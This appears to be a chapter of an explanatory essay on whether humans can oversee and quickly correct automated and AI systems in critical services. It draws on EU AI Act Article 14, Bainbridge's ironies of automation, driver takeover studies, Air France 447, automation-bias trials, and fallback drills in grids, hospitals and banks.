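The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. They must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They also need a "stop" button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. The article sets no limit on how long any of this may take.

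AI in critical services counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this applies only if the operator's government has designated it a "critical entity", so the same software could be high-risk at one power company and not at another, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

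| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand, or warning the control room of a likely outage |
| Cloud computing | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |

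The two kinds of electricity tool are hard to tell apart. The Commission reasons that a warning tool is only one of several precautions, and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But a missing warning can contribute to one, as it did at FirstEnergy in Ohio in 2003. Under the amended law, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, so a court might disagree with the Commission.

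Article 14 of the AI Act does not cover many of the systems that could start a fast cascade. The Act exempts military systems. In finance, its high-risk list includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but not trading or payments. Aviation has separate rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

Article 14 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the change took effect six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note it keeps up to date, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

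Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article now applies to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs a tool in November 2027 might never have to comply, though AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption.

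### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of oversight is so difficult. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when the system fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may operate it like a beginner. Emergencies also tend to require more skill than ordinary work. Because operators get less practice as systems become more reliable, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

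Operators also need to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Watching for rare faults is close to impossible. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

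Her paper is only a few pages long and mostly concerns industrial plants, but its reasoning applies at least as well to AI systems whose decisions are harder to follow. It doesn't justify removing people, though. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers too often treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, when few safety measures would work without it. Petrov's refusal to believe a missile warning is an example of such variation.

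### Noticing and reacting

The best measurements of how fast people take over come from partly automated cars. Takeover time runs from an alert or visible danger until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies, almost all of them done in driving simulators. Average times ranged from 0.87 seconds, when drivers only had to brake for a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when a countdown gave them a minute to take over.

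A review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took an average of 2.96 seconds to take over from automation, with a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds between the studies' averages. Drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so these figures partly measure how urgent the situation seemed. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster when the alert made a sound or vibrated, or when they had already practised a takeover. Age had no consistent effect.

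Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In the study with the countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, one driver in twenty would have needed more than 35 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers of this kind. They add that the studies measured how soon drivers took over, not how well, and that the drivers knew they were in an experiment. Another review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, although drivers typically touch the controls much sooner.

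Taking over from automation is easier for a driver than for a grid operator. The driver's task is familiar, the alert has one meaning, and the danger is usually visible through the windscreen. Spain's grid operators had 19 seconds between the first two large losses of generation. A driver could easily brake in that time, but an operator would first have had to work out what was wrong and which of hundreds of devices to switch.

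### Diagnosis on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's automation was conventional and used no AI. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings had become unreliable. The times below come from the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator.

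| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, and a co-pilot takes the controls |
| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest break |
| 2:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot noticed and reacted within seconds, but he raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept it up. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall, even though the ice had cleared within about a minute and the engines worked throughout.

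The automation made the diagnosis harder. When the measured airspeed fell extremely low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed, so the right action appeared to cause the problem. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, the gap Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier.

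The crash shows that trained people can react to a fault almost immediately and still not understand it after four minutes. With the branching ratio of 1.5 and ten-second rounds used earlier, a cascade would go through 26 rounds between the disconnection and the impact. One crash isn't enough to estimate how often crews fail in this way, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely.

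### Judgement when the machine gives advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to assume that all is well because the machine has raised no alarm. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training prevents it. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The advice was sound for half the doctors, and for the others it contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

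Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small, used written cases and had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. Still, these doctors had more preparation than many control-room staff are likely to get, and they were free to ignore the advice.

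Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Asking overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

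### Skills that fade

A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how using AI affects doctors when they later work without it. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

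Before, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that the doctors lost skill. Different patients came in the two periods, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences could remain. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose an ability. They may have paid less attention once they were used to the software pointing things out, in which case a reminder could restore much of their performance. But for somebody who has to take over in the next minute, lost attention is about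 as serious as lost skill.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

Some ways of controlling an automated system depend more on human speed than others. If a person must approve every action, a fault can't spread faster than the approvals, but a reviewer with 1,000 actions to approve in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

If a person supervises a system and can stop it, the system runs at full speed, but a failure can spread for as long as people take to correct it. Supervision could have worked in Ohio, but not in Spain once the large trips had begun. It also becomes harder as the number of systems grows. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten AI agents and wants to outlaw large swarms. He doesn't base the number on any measurement, and it presumably depends on how quickly the agents work and how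 much their tasks differ.

A stop button also works only if the system has a safe state to stop in. A trading program can stop sending orders, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe state. Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can shut down from those that must keep running while operators stabilise them.

The remaining option is to set limits in advance on what the system may do, how fast and how much, and to enforce them with a simple mechanism outside the AI. Market circuit breakers work this way. So does what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, in which an AI system gets narrow permissions, few connections, and ways to undo its actions. People still use their judgement, but they use it weeks earlier, when they have time to argue and run tests. Correction time then matters much less, because the limit applies before anybody has noticed the fault. For failures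 that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, however expensive, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and failure would be unacceptable.

Good limits are hard to choose. Suppose an AI system controls 200 large batteries, and a fixed rule limits each one to changing its output by 10 MW a minute. If a bad forecast reached all of them, their combined output could shift by 2,000 MW in a minute, four times the fall in renewable output in the minute before the large trips in Spain. To keep the total to 100 MW a minute, each battery would have to be limited to 0.5 MW a minute, or somebody would have to enforce a limit on the change in their combined output. A limit can also depend on the wrong measurement, as Spain's load shedding did, or have no connection to the system it should restrain, as at Knight Capital.

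Article 14 allows this approach, since providers can build safeguards into the system itself, but the standard for those safeguards is whether people can oversee the system effectively while it is running. A company could provide good displays, a trained supervisor and a working stop button, and still have no protection against a fault that spreads in ten seconds. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft article for putting little emphasis on what overseers themselves have to do. The final Act does require operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it includes no test of speed. It would help if providers also measured how long a typical operator and a slow one take to stop the system, and how far a fault could spread in the meantime.

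### Whether AI can shorten the correction time

AI could help most with diagnosis, which took most of the time in several of these cases. A tool that reads every log at once could well have found Amazon's empty address record in less than the 50 minutes its engineers took.

The benefit of an AI diagnostic tool depends on how often it is right and what people do when it is wrong. Suppose engineers need 30 minutes to diagnose a fault themselves, and the tool gives an answer in 3, which they always believe. If it is wrong, they spend 20 minutes on the wrong repair and then 30 on their own diagnosis, for a total of 53. The tool saves time on average if it is right more than 46% of the time. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61% of the older problems in SREGym, which would make the average about 22 minutes. It did so for only 28% of the new kinds, which would make the average 39 minutes, longer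 than with no tool. The engineers' times are invented, but they illustrate how a tool can speed up the correction of familiar faults and slow it down for unfamiliar ones, which are more likely to spread widely.

People would then also depend on a second AI. If it fails along with the first, perhaps because both use the same model or cloud provider, operators lose at once their automation and their means of understanding it. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about computer-generated displays, which could leave operators without the information they need if they disappeared in an emergency. She recommended that the most important readings reach the operator by direct wiring, with computers adding only the detail. She also thought if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

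An AI monitor is safer when its mistakes do little harm. If it can only pause a payment or isolate a server for a few minutes, a false alarm is a nuisance, and a fixed rule can still act when the monitor misses a problem. Operators could also diagnose some faults without the monitor every month, to keep the skill and find out how much slower they have become.

### Practice at running by hand

The most direct way to test whether people can take over is to switch the automation off. Critical services seldom do this at full scale, because a failed drill could cause an outage. In NERC's GridEx, the largest exercise of its kind for the North American grid, thousands of people respond to a simulated emergency while the real grid runs normally. Exercises like this test communication and decisions much better than they test whether people can still run the equipment by hand.

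In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, though a little rusty. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of control room staff, a drill that only checks whether they can operate the switches would miss the more serious weakness.

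For hospitals, the best evidence comes from real failures. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety reports from times when patient records were unavailable. In 46% of the reports, staff either had no procedure for working without the computers or didn't follow it. Staff file such reports when something goes wrong, so the proportion across all outages is probably lower.

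On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of equipment at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do so because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. Having both makes recovery much faster, but would not help against a cascade that takes half a minute.

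A large bank could not process all its payments by hand. If it handled ten million payments a day and a clerk could process one a minute, it would need more than 20,000 clerks working eight-hour shifts. A bank's realistic fallback is a simpler automated system that handles only the most urgent payments, such as wages and benefits, along with enough cash for everyone else to get through a few days. European banks already have to test their continuity plans at least once a year. A bank would learn more about AI from such a test if it switched off its AI tools without warning the staff on duty and timed how long they took to notice.
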